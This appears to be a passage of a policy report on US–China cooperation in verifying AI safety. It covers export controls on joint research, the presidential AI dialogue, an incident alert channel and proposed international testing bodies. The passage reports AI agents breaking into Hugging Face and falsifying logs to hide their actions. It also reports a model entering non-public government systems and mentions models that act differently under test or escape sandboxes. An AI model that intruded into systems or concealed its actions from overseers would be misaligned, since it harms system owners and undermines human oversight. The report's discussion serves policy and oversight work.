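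In earlier years NeurIPS handled such restrictions case by case, usually after accepting a paper, according to UDN's *AI頂級會議拒受制裁機構論文 中國多家學會抗議* ("Top AI conference refuses papers from sanctioned institutions; Chinese societies protest"). The China Computer Federation called for a boycott two days after the handbook appeared, and the Chinese Association of Automation followed the next day. On the day NeurIPS apologised, the China Association for Science and Technology stopped taking applications for funding to attend, according to Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*.

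The corrected policy covered only the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, which officials use mainly against terrorist groups and criminal organisations. Global Times counted 873 Chinese entities on that list, so the correction narrowed the restriction without removing it. By late November, the online NeurIPS (2026) handbook had one line on institutional eligibility, which referred authors to State Department guidelines. A researcher at Huawei would have to use those guidelines to work out whether to submit a paper.

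### Four universities test two models

Suppose researchers at Berkeley, Tsinghua, a French institute and a Singaporean university want to measure how well a closed American model and an open-weight Chinese model write attack code.

Researchers should start by checking everyone's employers. Bucknall and colleagues say that academics who work with a rival country usually have to do this, and also have to check whether the subject is on a control list. Even if no government has listed Tsinghua itself, a colleague there might also work for Zhipu, which grew out of a Tsinghua laboratory. Sending that person controlled software could count as sending it to Zhipu.

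All four teams can download the Chinese model. Berkeley may be able to buy ordinary access to the American one, but the developer's terms are likely to exclude Tsinghua. Berkeley could break its contract by lending Tsinghua an account, even if it broke no export law. The same contract determines whether Berkeley may pass on the model's answers.

Publishing the method is the easiest step. The US Bureau of Industry and Security confirms in its *Deemed Exports FAQs* that published information needs no licence, apart from some encryption code. The four teams can describe how they chose tasks, how many attempts they allowed and how they scored them. They can also send one another the draft first, because US rules treat a manuscript as published once its authors share it with fellow researchers with the intention of publishing it. If the American developer helps with the study, it may check the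 draft for its own secrets, but the teams should refuse it any right to suppress bad results. The main uncertainty is in Beijing, where Tsinghua may have to ask whether any of its contribution counts as restricted technology.

Berkeley can generally share unpublished code written for the project without a licence if the team plans to release it. It may need a licence for code it means to keep private, and should have that code classified under export rules before sending it. The exemption doesn't cover code that the American developer supplied in confidence, because that code is an input. The teams also need advice on the encryption used in the sealed tests described earlier, since US rules still cover some encryption software after publication. They need advice on attack software too, because American and European control lists include tools built to create or deliver software that breaks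 into computers, with exceptions for reporting security flaws. A program that launches the model's attacks automatically might qualify as such a tool, though one that checks whether a model found a hidden piece of text is unlikely to.

The simplest arrangement is for each team to use its own chips. Berkeley needs no export licence to run the tests in California, but anyone shipping H100s to Tsinghua would need one. The Singaporean university would now also need a licence for new advanced chips, but the November rule concerns shipments, so it should not stop the university from using chips it already has. The rules on remote access are less clear. The eight chips in this project are far below the threshold, but the data centre may have other Chinese customers. Legal 500 describes the limit as applying to "companies", so it is unclear whether a state university counts. Tsinghua could use Huawei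 chips instead, but BIS warned in 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips may itself violate American rules. Berkeley should therefore get legal advice before helping Tsinghua set them up.

Dangerous test material is the hardest to share. The teams can freely exchange tasks based on published software flaws. If they add questions about weapons, some answers may be defence technical data, which comes under separate State Department rules. According to Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Regulatory Agencies*, the department's general policy is to refuse licences for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Training a foreigner can also count as an export under these rules. Berkeley should assume it cannot share such material with Tsinghua, and nobody on the team may share classified material.

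The models' answers are the most uncertain part. Suppose the closed model finds a flaw in widely used software and writes working code to exploit it. Publishing that code before engineers repair the flaw would be reckless, but if the team keeps the code secret, it can't rely on the exemption to share it with Tsinghua. The law thus makes it easier to publish results than to share them privately with three trusted partners. The teams would do best to agree in advance that whoever finds such a flaw will report it to the software's maker and give the other teams only the score.

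A university lawyer could clear most of this project, though perhaps not quickly. Bucknall and colleagues note that few existing tools for managing research risk deal with the details of a particular technology. Berkeley can check lists of restricted names and items to find out whether it may send a file, but those lists don't show whether the file would help a rival build a better hacking model.

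### How much work do the rules deter?

Nobody has a good count of safety projects that researchers abandoned for legal reasons, but surveys and interviews suggest that researchers fear much more than the law prohibits. From late 2021 to early 2022, the sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Of these, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 65 percent were worried about collaborating with China. The US Justice Department was then ending its China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that, according to The Wire China, ended up targeting mainly scholars of Chinese heritage. The survey covered all fields, not only AI, and people who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer it.

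More recent evidence comes mostly from individuals. A computer scientist at a leading American public university told The Wire China that "everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side". Although he publishes his research openly, he is very careful when dealing with colleagues in China, and he now struggles to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. UDN describes a doctoral student in the United States who had interned at a Chinese institution before the American government sanctioned it. The student later met what he called a "soft limit" when applying for jobs.

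The share of NeurIPS authors working in China has grown, though the reasons are harder to establish. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, a research centre, tracked 10,280 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025. They found that 41 percent worked in China, up from 27 percent in 2022, and 34 percent in the United States, down from 46 percent. *The two-horse AI talent race*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that the share of authors with first degrees from China who work there rose from 57 to 69 percent. Had it stayed at 57 percent, about 700 more of the 5,903 Chinese-educated authors in the sample would be working abroad.

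Ma and Yang think barriers to entering the United States probably explain part of the change, and better opportunities in China another part. Pay at Chinese AI companies has come fairly close to Silicon Valley levels. Chinese-educated researchers have also become a larger share of those working in the United States, which is hard to reconcile with a general flight from the country. The sample includes only authors with detailed online profiles, who may differ from other authors.

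Visa problems can also prevent researchers from meeting outside the United States. Chinese authors submitted the most papers to IJCAI, a large AI conference held in Germany in August 2026, but visa problems kept many of them away, according to Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* ("IJCAI 2026 in review"). Chinese researchers had kept submitting papers even after the China Computer Federation lowered the conference's ranking. The threat to remove NeurIPS from the federation's list may therefore deter fewer people than the NeurIPS organisers feared.

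### The case for the controls

The American government wants to stop China from using advanced chips to strengthen its armed forces. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes its rules as limiting China's ability both to buy such chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". This aim is reasonable, and a general exemption for "safety research" would be easy to abuse because exporters cannot reliably ensure that buyers use the chips only for safety tests. It is more sensible to control the machines and let published knowledge circulate, as the law roughly does.

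Chip limits could also give the United States something to offer in return for verification. If Chinese companies want American chips they cannot otherwise get, Washington could allow the sales on condition that the chips report their location or sign records of their work. The November rule already does something similar with data centres. It requires suppliers to know who the customers are and treats a centre that does not provide information as a risk. A joint agreement could reuse these records.

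This leverage lasts only as long as China needs the chips. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI accelerators to China in the first half of 2026, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, according to research firm IDC's figures in iXBT's *Доля Nvidia на китайском рынке ИИ-ускорителей рухнула до 34%* (2026) ("Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI accelerator market has collapsed to 34%"). Huawei shipped 572,000. These figures don't measure the chips' power, and Nvidia's best chips remain well ahead. But a verification scheme that worked only on Nvidia hardware would have missed about two-thirds of the accelerators shipped to China in those six months.

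Export controls and Beijing's support for Chinese chipmakers both encourage Chinese companies to switch to domestic chips. The controls may therefore slow China's most ambitious training runs now but reduce what the United States can ask for in exchange for chips later. If American officials want to trade chips for verification, they have a reason to make the offer while Chinese companies still want to buy.

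## What have governments agreed, and what keeps them apart?

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to hold talks on AI, to set up a channel for serious AI incidents, and to keep people in charge of decisions about nuclear weapons. They have not agreed on any test, inspection or limit that either government could check in the other's country. Most of the progress has come around meetings between the two presidents, where tariffs, drugs and computer chips also take up the leaders' time.

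### From Bletchley to Shenzhen

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union endorsed a non-binding declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm.

The American and Chinese governments held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials complained about Chinese misuse of AI, Chinese officials complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on a narrower point, that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide over life and death").

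In Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formally set one up, The Straits Times reported. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first round in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("The US–China AI dialogue begins"). After a presidential summit later that month, the White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named with Trump's preferred term for AI. Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

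On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides to use the next round to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, a 2026 article on ChinaTechNews). This would bring the official talks much closer to what the scientists in Venice and Singapore had asked for. But a government can describe how it tests models without showing anyone the results, so an exchange of practices would not verify anything by itself.

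Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China called the discussions constructive and said both sides had promised to cooperate more on AI, but neither announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next day Bessent told an American television channel that the presidents had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

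This promise goes well beyond the 2024 understanding, but it is harder to confirm. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, did not find it in any of the written statements released after the talks. Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency, as cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

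One question raised in Centrum.cz is whether a commander's approval of a whole operation would be enough, or whether someone would have to confirm each strike. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that commanders under pressure might come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A commander who approved every recommendation without thinking would still satisfy Bessent's wording. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Monitoring would presumably require access to some of each country's most secret systems.

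The governments describe their talks differently too.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Agenda | Tests before release, human control, incident warnings | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Military use, after Shenzhen | A person must be involved in every major operation | AI must remain under human control |
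| Global rules | Opposition to "globalist regulation" | A central role for the United Nations |

UDN gave 27 November as the date of the next round of AI talks. On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the US–China AI dialogue discuss next?"), still treated the round as upcoming and suggested that the two sides discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Until either government publishes an account of the November round, we should not assume that it took place or that it produced the exchange of testing practices Bessent expected.

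### An alert channel without rules

The incident channel is the most practical thing the two governments have agreed on. But they have not said publicly who will staff it, what counts as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Specialists have suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

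Two incidents from the summer of 2026 show why the choice between these rules matters. In July, nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Washington would have had to tell Beijing under Triolo's rule, but probably not under Chan's. In June, another OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Neither rule clearly covers this case, because the computers were in a third country, although Chinese officials would have good reason to want to know.

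Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Christopher LaRoche, whom EconoTimes cites, warns that without shared criteria, an affected government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

An alert may not show whether an intrusion was accidental, because an attacker can also claim to have had an accident. Suppose that one in ten serious intrusions is accidental, and that the government responsible reports 90 percent of its accidents but also passes off 10 percent of its attacks as accidents. Out of 100 intrusions, the other government would receive nine true reports and nine false ones. If tamper-evident records of the agents' actions made lying harder and cut the share of attacks passed off as accidents to 1 percent, about 91 percent of the reports would be true. The channel would therefore work much better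 if engineers first built some of the tools for verifying compliance.

A government also cannot report what its companies have not told it. Triolo says both countries would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes how far the United States is from a uniform system. California's law includes public reporting in four categories of risk, and California and New York have coordinated their definitions of an AI incident. But a federal order of June 2026 relies on developers to volunteer access to their models for up to 30 days before release, and it rules out compulsory licensing.

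玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, has proposed more demanding terms for the channel. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the November US–China AI dialogue discuss?"), it says the two sides should settle which incidents they must report, how quickly, what information they must share, and what happens if one of them fails to report. It also calls for a common definition of a "major risk", which the two sides need before they can agree on a threshold. Because of the account's link to the broadcaster, these proposals are probably close to official thinking, though they do not commit the government to anything.

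It quotes California state senator Jerry McNerney, who thinks his state could begin cooperating before Washington does. California could offer tested definitions and reporting forms, but it could not respond to a Chinese alert on behalf of the US government.

### Testing bodies in separate networks

Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, who could work within existing AI safety institutions. But the two countries' institutions do not match well, and they do not belong to a common network.

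Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. In November 2024, they and similar bodies elsewhere launched the international network that ran the joint tests. In 2025, both institutes and the network dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute in February, the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June, and the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December.

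Testing has continued under the new names, which mainly reflect a change in political priorities. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI.

China does not belong to the network. In February 2025, Chinese institutions presented their own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in Paris. The association is a coalition of existing research bodies, including Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, whereas CAISI is a government office with its own testing agreements. American officials who wanted to compare results would first have to find out which member could represent the Chinese government. The Beijing Academy is also on the US Entity List.

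The officials in charge of the talks are not mainly testers either. The June order makes the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency the leads on access to new models. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, has only a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not specify whether the government will use its 30 days to evaluate the models.

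China's Commerce Ministry says the first AI dialogue took place under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This gives the dialogue senior officials and a regular schedule, but also exposes it to trade disputes. After Washington tightened its chip rules on 16 November, the ministry said the new rules violated the presidents' understandings, and it threatened countermeasures. It then extended a pause on export restrictions on some critical minerals, as The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reported, so the trade truce survived. If a later dispute ends the truce, the AI talks may stop for reasons unrelated to AI.

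### What Europe and Singapore want

The European Union wants evidence that does not come from Washington, Beijing or the AI companies. At a United Nations meeting on AI in Geneva in July 2026, the European Commission's Roberto Viola called for a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. But the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, while letting the act's transparency rules take effect on 2 August.

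Europe is also closer to Washington than its talk of independence suggests. In June the EU, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI technology and rare earths. Yet many members are uneasy about depending on the United States. Tanner and colleagues summarise a closed discussion in which participants said that many signatories wanted assurances of continued access to American frontier models, after the US government had held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Several companies were turning to Chinese models where American ones were harder to get or too expensive. European buyers may end up using models from either country, so they have a practical interest in tests that work equally well on both.

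Singapore has concentrated on practical work, such as the network's multilingual tests and the scientific exchanges. In July 2026 it also joined the AI for Good Global Commission, a group of about 44 heads of state and government, UN officials and company executives. The commission's stated priority is the 2.2 billion people without internet access, so it is unlikely to do much for verification. But joining fits Singapore's habit of entering bodies where it can deal with larger powers and companies without choosing between them.

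Singapore can provide a room, a testing method and a respected institute. It can't make either government disclose an incident.

### Why each side suspects the other

The American complaint that gets the most attention is about distillation, which means training a model on a rival's outputs. In September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of it, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. They said the companies had likely acted with "Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker accusation than saying Beijing ordered it. China denied the accusation, but neither side offered much evidence. An outsider would need the American companies' access records and the Chinese companies' training data to tell who is right, and both are secret.

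American officials also fear losing their lead. According to Bloomberg Intelligence figures in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals on benchmarks by about 15 percent early in 2026, 9 percent in May, and 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. These figures may understate the remaining gap, since scores bunch together near the top of an easy test.

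Amodei warned in his September essay that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the US and the world". Bessent similarly argues that American laboratories have to stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says are already being used in cyberattacks.

Chinese critics such as Dong suspect that safety standards protect American companies. Bessent gave them more reason to in May, when he said he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead. He added that the United States would put its own best practices and values into the guardrails "and then roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. George Chen of The Asia Group told The Straits Times that Beijing sees this "zero sum" attitude as the main problem.

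A self-interested author can still write a good test, however. Chinese scientists could check whether an American test for cyberattack skills measures what it should by running the test on an open-weight model. Their objection is stronger against the rules for using the score, such as a threshold that happens to admit American models and exclude Chinese ones. Joint design would help with both the test and the threshold, but Bessent's description in May left little room for it.

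The governments also disagree about who should write global rules. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, VOA reported. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, though in Shenzhen he said "we have to be careful". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the same month that the UN should have a central role and that China was willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* ("China's foreign ministry to maintain communication with the US through AI dialogue"). For now, both governments accept bilateral talks more readily than each other's ideas about global rules.

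### The summer of 2026

The summits of June and July 2026 showed this disagreement. On 15–17 June the leaders of the G7, a group of wealthy democracies, met in Évian, France. They had lunch with technology executives, including some from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and their discussions of AI centred on supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. The following week the United States held its Pax Silica summit in Washington, where it and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of AI-driven growth. Ten new partners joined the Pax Silica initiative, bringing it to 24 signatories.

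In July China held its own conference in Shanghai, where 29 countries signed an agreement to set up an international AI organisation that Beijing had proposed. No Western country joined it. Some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the organisation was mostly for show, and they also questioned what Pax Silica had to offer. Several feared that the two projects together would make countries see AI governance as a choice between two camps.

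The UN meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July was the only one that included all 193 member states. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. China's delegation and others also had priorities other than safety. In more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting, governments were the only group whose top priority was building countries' capacity to use AI. Most other groups put safety first. A government with few chips and few trained engineers may see verification as a problem for richer countries.

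In Geneva that week, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, also invited organisations around the world to pool their resources for evaluating AI models. Western institutes could test how serious the offer is by proposing that both sides run the same evaluation on a Chinese open-weight model and compare the results.

Governments differ more in their institutions than in how they describe the risks. Participants in the closed discussion noted that Chinese AI law uses the same broad categories as the international safety reports, namely misuse, malfunction and systemic risk. But they thought the United States and China might adopt separate standards for AI agents. If American and Chinese agents record their actions in incompatible ways, investigators will find it harder to reconstruct an incident involving both.

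### Is official contact worth the risk?

Official talks can become an excuse for inaction. During the Cold War, Cochran suspected the Reagan administration of promoting an elaborate monitoring method to put off a complete test ban. An administration that dislikes binding rules could likewise point to the dialogue when members of Congress ask for them. Some already have, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat who called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development.

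China could also use the talks to gain time to catch up, and its Commerce Ministry has already cited the presidents' understandings in objecting to American chip controls. But so far the dialogue has not stopped the United States from restricting China's access to chips. Washington issued its latest controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent defended them the day after.

Espionage is a more serious worry for technical exchanges, and the memory of the Cox report could make American laboratories cautious. The sensible response is to choose the subject of an exchange carefully. In October, Chan proposed "selective sharing", which would begin with limited information about incidents, some of it already public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested comparing methods for testing models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and for building sandboxes, the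 isolated environments meant to contain a model. The general design of a sandbox seems fairly safe to share, but a list of the ways models have escaped from a particular one does not, because an attacker could use it.

Other experienced observers expect less. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at the same event that arms control was the wrong framework for now, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data needed to negotiate it. He preferred to start with standards and principles. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow, though he thought dialogue could still build confidence. The lack of data Lewis described is a reason to take joint measurements before negotiating limits, as seismologists did before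 the governments ratified the nuclear test treaty.

Narrow contact could stop an accident from turning into a crisis. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, argues that an alert system does not require trust, only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable. His argument is persuasive in principle, but earlier direct lines have a poor record. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes mistakenly bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thinks the two governments could easily set up an AI alert system but doubts they would use it effectively.

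Contact between their armed forces is more encouraging. American and Chinese officers met in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai in November to review their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). A separate group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The state-run newspaper quotes a Chinese expert who says such contact reduces miscalculation. Nobody can measure how many collisions it has prevented, if any, but the two sides have agreed rules to review and their officers have already met.

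The AI channel could copy this arrangement with little effort. Technical staff could meet twice a year to review incidents that companies have already made public, and each side could occasionally send the other a practice alert and time the reply. None of this would require a frontier model, a controlled chip or a secret test. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida, where they could name the people who would answer alerts.

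## Which joint scientific bodies have been proposed to set verification standards?

No international body has yet written a test for a dangerous AI ability that both the American and Chinese governments accept. Scientists and standards specialists have proposed several bodies that might do so, and China has founded an AI organisation of its own. The proposals are hard to compare because people use words like "oversight" and "coordination" for five different jobs:

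- summarising evidence, which means reading published research and telling governments what it shows
- funding research into better methods
- writing test standards, so that laboratories in different countries measure the same thing in the same way
- running tests on actual models
- inspecting compliance, which means checking whether a company or state has kept a commitment

A government gives up almost nothing when a body summarises published papers, more when foreign examiners test its companies' models, and more still when inspectors enter its data centres. A body meant to do all five jobs may therefore have to wait until governments accept inspections.

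Some of the jobs also interfere with each other. Tanner and colleagues report that the co-chairs of a UN scientific panel on AI refused to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's evidence. A laboratory that tested a foreign company's model and also decided the penalty would have a similar problem.

### What the scientists asked for

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from the 2024 Venice dialogue, proposes an international body of national AI safety authorities. Each state would first create an authority able to detect and respond to domestic AI incidents. The international body would then ensure that every member adopted a minimum set of measures, including model registration, disclosure, and tripwires (agreed warning signs that trigger a response). After that, it would set standards and use verification methods to enforce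 them.

This order is sensible because a regulator can start a register with a form and a database, whereas most methods for checking another country's computing need years of research. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also lists registration of large training runs as an option for verification, according to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*.

The Venice body would help to audit its members' regulations, while national authorities dealt with the companies. The UN's civil aviation agency similarly audits the governments that regulate airlines, not the airlines. Rival governments may find this easier to accept, since the body's staff would not have to enter OpenAI or DeepSeek. But an audit of written rules could miss an authority that quietly waived them for a favoured company. The Venice scientists partly addressed this by asking for independent auditors with access to developers'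 staff, systems and records.

A company's duties would depend on an early-warning threshold, a level of ability suggesting that a model may be close to a red line. Models below the threshold would need only limited tests. For a model above it, the developer would submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community. The state could require independent experts to approve the safety case before training continued. Strict reviewers might have to reject every such model, because nobody can yet give strong mathematical assurance about frontier systems.

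The signatories proposed that separate Global AI Safety and Verification Funds, paid for by governments and philanthropists, support the research. The version of the statement in Noema says the funds should eventually equal a third of spending on AI research and development, while the text archived by AGORA says only "a significant fraction". If the world spent $90 billion a year on AI research, a third would be $30 billion, more than 300 times the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute.

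The scientists who met in Shanghai in 2025 asked for a body to coordinate standards and verification for red lines. It would write test standards and perhaps inspect compliance. Its task would be narrower than the Venice body's but harder to start, because it depends on measurements that nobody has agreed on. For example, the rule "A model must not deceive its overseers" can be verified only once someone decides which test reveals deception and how often a model may fail it.

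Both bodies remained proposals in late 2026. The closest existing counterpart to the Venice body is the international network of AI safety institutes, which runs joint tests but does not include China.

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, published an open letter. They asked for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems with strong cyber skills and to keep a registry of serious security incidents, according to a Reuters story carried in Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). They also wanted developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. The body's containment rules might be easier to verify than a claim about deception, since an inspector can check whether a computer has a network connection.

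The letter responded to a summer of incidents and to the voluntary safety accord that six American companies had signed at the White House in September. Governments may not see the need for another body. A few days earlier, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems.

### Who should be a member?

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three possible groups of countries on responsiveness (how quickly the group could write and revise standards), legitimacy (whether enough countries and interests take part for others to trust the result) and expertise.

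| Members | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration: the United States, the EU and nine mostly allied countries | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
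| All members of the existing international standards committee on AI | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

The ratings are the paper's own judgments, but the reasons for them are mostly convincing. Like-minded countries can agree on a threshold faster because they have similar ideas about acceptable risk. But China would then have good reason to reject a threshold it had no part in choosing.

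The paper suggests that the group with China might work better with just one testing body from each country, because China may not want to join a forum full of American allies. It identifies American suspicion of China's conduct in international organisations as the likely main obstacle. It recommends procedures, such as incident response plans, as the most suitable subject for the group. The two governments now need such a procedure for the alert channel they announced in September 2026, but they have not set up a standards group to write one.

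The Seoul countries could also draft a standard quickly and then submit it to the wider committee, where China and many poorer countries would have a vote on it.

### The bodies that already exist

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to summarise evidence. Its 40 members come from every region of the world, and Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. In July 2026 it published a preliminary report covering seven subjects, from the science of AI to child safety. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that by the time policymakers have clear evidence about AI, it may be too late to act on it.

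The panel has since shown that it can work fairly quickly. In September, about ten weeks after agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, it released a brief on the attack. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), says that stopping this incident does not show that people can reliably control AI agents. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring either.

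The panel's appointment lasts three years. The UN's wider dialogue on AI governance, which uses the panel's findings, has a mandate for only one more session, in May 2027.

Two private organisations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), already run a joint committee on AI called SC 42. It writes standards but does not test models or inspect anyone. In August 2024 it had 39 participating members and 26 observers. It had published 31 standards and had 35 in development. The standards cover topics such as terminology, risk management and the robustness of neural networks, but few are specific to frontier models.

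Each country has one representative body and an equal vote. Under ISO's rules, a draft standard fails if more than a quarter of the votes are against it. If all 39 members voted, ten could block a draft, but neither the United States nor China could do so alone. No other body in this section has such a clear way to proceed when a powerful member objects. The standards are voluntary, however, so a country that loses the vote can ignore them.

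China has put most of its diplomatic effort into the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Shanghai-based body that 29 countries agreed to set up in July 2026. Premier Li Qiang proposed it a year earlier. The signatories included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* ("China wants to dictate the rules of artificial intelligence. Europe stays behind") reports that a Chinese spokesman said China was the first country to ratify the agreement and WAICO had 38 founding members. The agreement took effect on 26 November, according to the Russian website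 Klerk.ru.

A council makes WAICO's decisions and a secretariat carries them out. The council can admit observers and create working groups, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). WAICO's priorities are to help developing countries use AI, to match countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and to support the UN. It also plans joint research, but verification is not one of its priorities. At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. A member could propose a testing department in the same way.

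Ten of WAICO's 29 original signatories were African, although critics cited by Tanner and colleagues said it had few African participants. The same critics thought WAICO was mostly for show, which is a fairer complaint for now. But The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* argues that WAICO could shape how countries use AI without any formal authority. If it trains a country's engineers and helps supply their models, the engineers may well adopt the tests that come with those models.

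### What each body could do

The table compares these bodies with a small expert group, described later, that could start work without a treaty. "Open" means the proposal leaves the question undecided.

| Body | Members | Mandate | Access to models | Who chooses thresholds | Funding | If a member objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venice body | National safety authorities | Standards, later compliance | Through independent auditors | Open, though scientists would seek consensus | Open, with separate funds for research | Others could restrict access to their markets |
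| Shanghai body | Open | Standards and verification for red lines | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| US–China standards group | One testing body from each, perhaps with others | Standards, mainly for procedures | Little needed for procedures | Both sides, by negotiation | Probably national budgets | Work stops |
| Body in the October letter | Open | Containment standards, incident registry | Independent oversight | The body, for containment | Open | Open |
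| UN panel | 40 experts | Summaries of evidence | Relies on existing research | Nobody | UN support | It can still publish |
| ISO/IEC committee | National standards bodies | Voluntary standards | None | Members, by vote | Partly sales of standards | The majority can outvote a few |
| WAICO | 38 states | Technical help and cooperation | None announced | No threshold role announced | Open | The council decides |
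| Small expert group | About 25 specialists | Developing and trying out tests | Open-weight models first | Governments, separately | Shared grants | It publishes both views |

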